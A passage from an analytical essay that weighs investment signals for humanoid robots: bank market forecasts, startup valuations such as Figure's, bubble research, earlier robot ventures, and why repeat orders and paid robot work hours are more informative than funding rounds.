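A market's value is an even less direct guide, because it depends on both the number of robots sold and their price. Goldman's figures imply an average price of about $27,000 per robot. If makers sold the same 1.4 million robots for $10,000 each, the market would be worth $14 billion, and the forecast would look far too high even though robots had become more affordable.

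Comparing Goldman's forecast with Figure's valuation shows how poorly the two kinds of signal fit together. Suppose that Figure's investors want 20% a year for ten years, and that the stock market will then value the company at five times its annual sales:

$39bn × 1.2¹⁰ / 5 ≈ $48bn of sales in 2035

Figure alone would need more revenue than Goldman forecasts for the whole industry. If investors gave it a 50% chance of success, it would need about $97 billion. Figure might earn some of that by charging for work instead of selling machines, and Goldman's forecast may leave out such income. Otherwise, investors are too optimistic or Goldman's forecast is too low.

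Banks gain from interest in robots whether or not the forecasts come true, because they earn fees when companies list and commissions when people trade. More than a dozen companies in the robot supply chain have listed in Hong Kong since 2025, and over 30 more are waiting, according to a count cited by City News Service. In *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), Roni Michaely and Kent Womack found that shares did worse after a "buy" recommendation from the bank that had brought the company to market than after one from an unaffiliated bank.

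In 2003 ten firms paid about $1.4 billion to settle charges over biased research. They included Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Merrill Lynch, which Bank of America later bought. The settlement put barriers between research and banking, and JPMorgan's first report on Unitree shows that analysts do publish unwelcome opinions. Self-interest can't explain every error, because several of the banks' short-term shipment forecasts were too low.

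### Bubbles and the hype cycle

Economic historians have studied whether a rush of investment is a sign that a technology will work. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch compared 88 technologies over 150 years, including ones that had no bubble, to avoid the usual mistake of studying only famous manias. They found that bubbles were more likely when a technology's future was very uncertain, when investors could buy shares in companies that specialised in it, when inexperienced investors were buying, and when the technology made a good story.

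Humanoids now meet all four conditions. The public can buy shares in Unitree, a specialised company, and the rush for Yunji's shares suggests that many small investors are taking part. Robots that look like people have made good stories for a century. By this account, investors would be putting a lot of money into humanoids whether useful ones were five years away or thirty.

A technology can still succeed after a stock bubble bursts. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America lost more than 95% of their value between 1929 and 1932, but the proportion of American homes with a radio rose from about 40% in 1930 to more than 80% in 1940. Investors who sold in 1929 were right about the price, but would have been wrong to conclude that people wouldn't buy radios.

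The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi argue that prices can rise and crash like this without anyone being irrational. Part of their argument is that uncertainty itself makes a young company more valuable. Suppose that a company will pay $1 per share next year, that the payment will then grow at a rate g for ever, and that investors want a return of 12%. The share is worth 1/(0.12 − g):

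Growth certain to be 5%: 1/0.07 = $14.29  
Growth equally likely to be 0% or 10%: (8.33 + 50)/2 = $29.17

Two companies can have the same average expected growth of 5%, yet the one with more uncertain growth can be worth twice as much, because success would add more to its value than failure would take away. A high valuation for Figure or Unitree could therefore mean that investors are very uncertain about what will happen, rather than that they expect robots soon.

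In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi explain why share prices may crash just as a new technology is succeeding. While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt only its investors, who can spread that risk by owning other assets. As wide adoption becomes more likely, the whole economy begins to depend on the technology. Investors can no longer spread the risk, so they demand a higher return and pay less for the shares. American railway shares before the Civil War and internet shares around 2000 broadly fit the model. But researchers can see the pattern only afterwards, in technologies that people did adopt, so it offers little help in predicting whether people will adopt humanoid robots.

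The research firm Gartner's "hype cycle" gives a simpler account, in which expectations soar, collapse into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recover as the technology becomes productive. The venture capitalist Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 200 technologies, over 50 of which appeared only once. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover. These figures are rough, since someone has to judge when a technology has recovered, but they are enough to show that a crash in robot shares wouldn't imply a later recovery.

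### Earlier investments in robots

Investors have been enthusiastic about capable robots before. Rethink Robotics, which Brooks co-founded, raised about $150 million from backers including Jeff Bezos's investment firm and Goldman Sachs. It closed in 2018 after a planned sale fell through. Bezos has since backed Figure, Physical Intelligence and Skild. This is consistent with how venture investing works, because an investor who backs several attempts needs only one to succeed.

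In 2013 Google bought eight robotics companies in about six months, including Boston Dynamics. Few companies knew more about AI or had more money. Andy Rubin, who ran the programme, left in 2014, and Google's parent company agreed to sell Boston Dynamics in 2017 and closed the Japanese humanoid maker Schaft in 2018. It would have been a mistake to take the purchases as a sign that general-purpose robots were a few years away, because thirteen years later they still have not arrived.

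Jibo, a talking robot for the kitchen table, raised more than $3 million from the public in 2014 and about $70 million from professional investors. It reached customers in 2017 at $899, when a smart speaker could do many of the same things for much less. The company collapsed the next year. Its investors misjudged the competition at least as much as the technology. A general-purpose robot could also work well and still lose sales to cheaper machines that each do one job.

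Willow Garage, a Californian laboratory that closed in 2014, is harder to call a failure because its work made later robots easier to build, even though it never became a profitable company. Scott Hassan, who had written early code for Google, funded it from 2006. The laboratory built the $400,000 robot that folded towels at Berkeley and created ROS, free software that robotics laboratories still use worldwide.

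Some robot investments have done very well. Amazon bought the warehouse-robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012, and by 2025 it had more than a million robots in its warehouses. But Kiva's robots had a narrow job, and no robot meant to do many different things has had comparable success.

### What investors know and what money buys

Investment may be a useful signal because investors can see things the public can't. They can ask for failure rates, watch demonstrations that haven't been edited to show only the best attempt, and speak to customers. Dina reports that two existing shareholders, Avenir and Lux Capital, are in talks to lead Physical Intelligence's new funding round. They have presumably followed the company's results closely, so their willingness to pay a higher price should be some evidence of its progress. That evidence is weaker because a higher price also raises the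 reported value of the shares they already own.

Investors can misjudge a technology even when they have private information about it. Ford owned a large part of the self-driving company Argo and must have known its results well, but it kept investing for years before giving up.

Investment can also help to cause what it predicts. Ken Goldberg's comparison, in which the text behind a language model would take 100,000 years to read, shows what money might do. Suppose that an hour of recorded robot work costs $50 for the operator and the machine (an invented figure). Recording 100,000 years of it would cost:

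100,000 × 8,760 hours × $50 ≈ $44 billion

At the rate PitchBook recorded in early 2026, investors put that much into robotics and physical AI in about eight months. They won't spend it all on data, and more hours of data on the same tasks may not help much. Still, industry may be able to pay for data that a university laboratory would expect to need decades to collect.

Figure is renting computing power from Nscale in a deal initially worth $3.5 billion, although Figure has raised only about $2.3 billion in its history (ServerNews, *Figure AI потратит $3,5 млрд на аренду у Nscale ИИ-мощностей*). Nscale will also invest in Figure. The first chips should start work in the second half of 2027, so if computing power is what Figure's robots lack, the deal can't make much difference before then. Figure will probably need more investors to pay for the deal, so a loss of confidence could slow its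 research as well as lower its share price.

Money should help most with things people already know how to buy, such as factories, gearboxes and hours of recorded work. It is less certain to produce a new idea. Large investments are therefore better evidence that companies could mass-produce a working robot soon after it appears than they are of when it will appear.

### Measures that carry more information than valuations

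Suppose that 20% of robot start-ups have a really useful product. Investors fund 90% of those, but also 60% of the others. Customers who have tried a robot order more in 60% of cases if it is useful and 10% if it isn't. All of these numbers are invented, but they show why some evidence is worth more than other evidence:

After a funding round: odds of 0.25 × 90/60 = 0.375, or 27%  
After a repeat order: odds of 0.25 × 60/10 = 1.5, or 60%

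A repeat order is stronger evidence than a first order because customers are much less likely to reorder a robot that doesn't work well. Robot makers have so far given little evidence of repeat orders. Reuters' *Shares in China's Unitree soars more than five-fold in Shanghai debut* reports that many of Unitree's sales have been one-off purchases, often by universities and research institutes. Unitree is profitable, so there is clearly some demand for its products, but a university buying one robot to study it doesn't show that the robot can do a job.

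Pre-orders are a weaker signal still, especially if the buyer can cancel for free. Stanciuc (2026), in *London robotics startup Humanoid raises $152M Series A*, reports that Humanoid claims 34,000 pre-orders. By Counterpoint's count, that is more humanoids than all makers worldwide shipped in the first half of 2026. The number of those customers who pay, and then order again, will be far more informative.

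Revenue can also overstate demand. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, says in Global Times' *Unitree shares surge 16.15%, market value tops 200b yuan* that some robot companies rely heavily on sales to related parties, such as their own affiliates. A carmaker that owns shares in a robot start-up may also buy its robots partly to support the investment. Orders from customers with no stake in the maker are better evidence, particularly when a factory pays from its ordinary budget rather than a research fund.

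Customers' spending on everything besides the robot itself may be an even stronger signal. Kelkar estimates that installation and safety equipment make up most of the cost of deployment, so a factory that pays for them must expect to keep using robots for some time. If a trial fails, the factory can resell the robot but can't recover what it spent on rearranging the production line.

Paid hours of work come closest to measuring a robot's usefulness, provided that the price covers the cost. The Hindustan Times describes two San Francisco companies that sell house cleaning by the hour. Tau Robotics charges $60 an hour and brings a humanoid robot. Asimov sends a human cleaner wearing sensors. Because it wants the data, it offers the first three hours free and then charges from $10 an hour. Asimov's investors partly subsidize this low price, and demand for the service would show very little about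 what customers would pay for a robot.

A useful statistic would therefore be the number of hours of robot work that unrelated customers buy at a price above the full cost, including any remote operators. For general-purpose robots, the variety of tasks and buildings those hours cover also matters. A company could sell a million hours of moving the same bins in one warehouse, and its investors might earn good returns, without its robots getting any closer to being able to clear a kitchen table.
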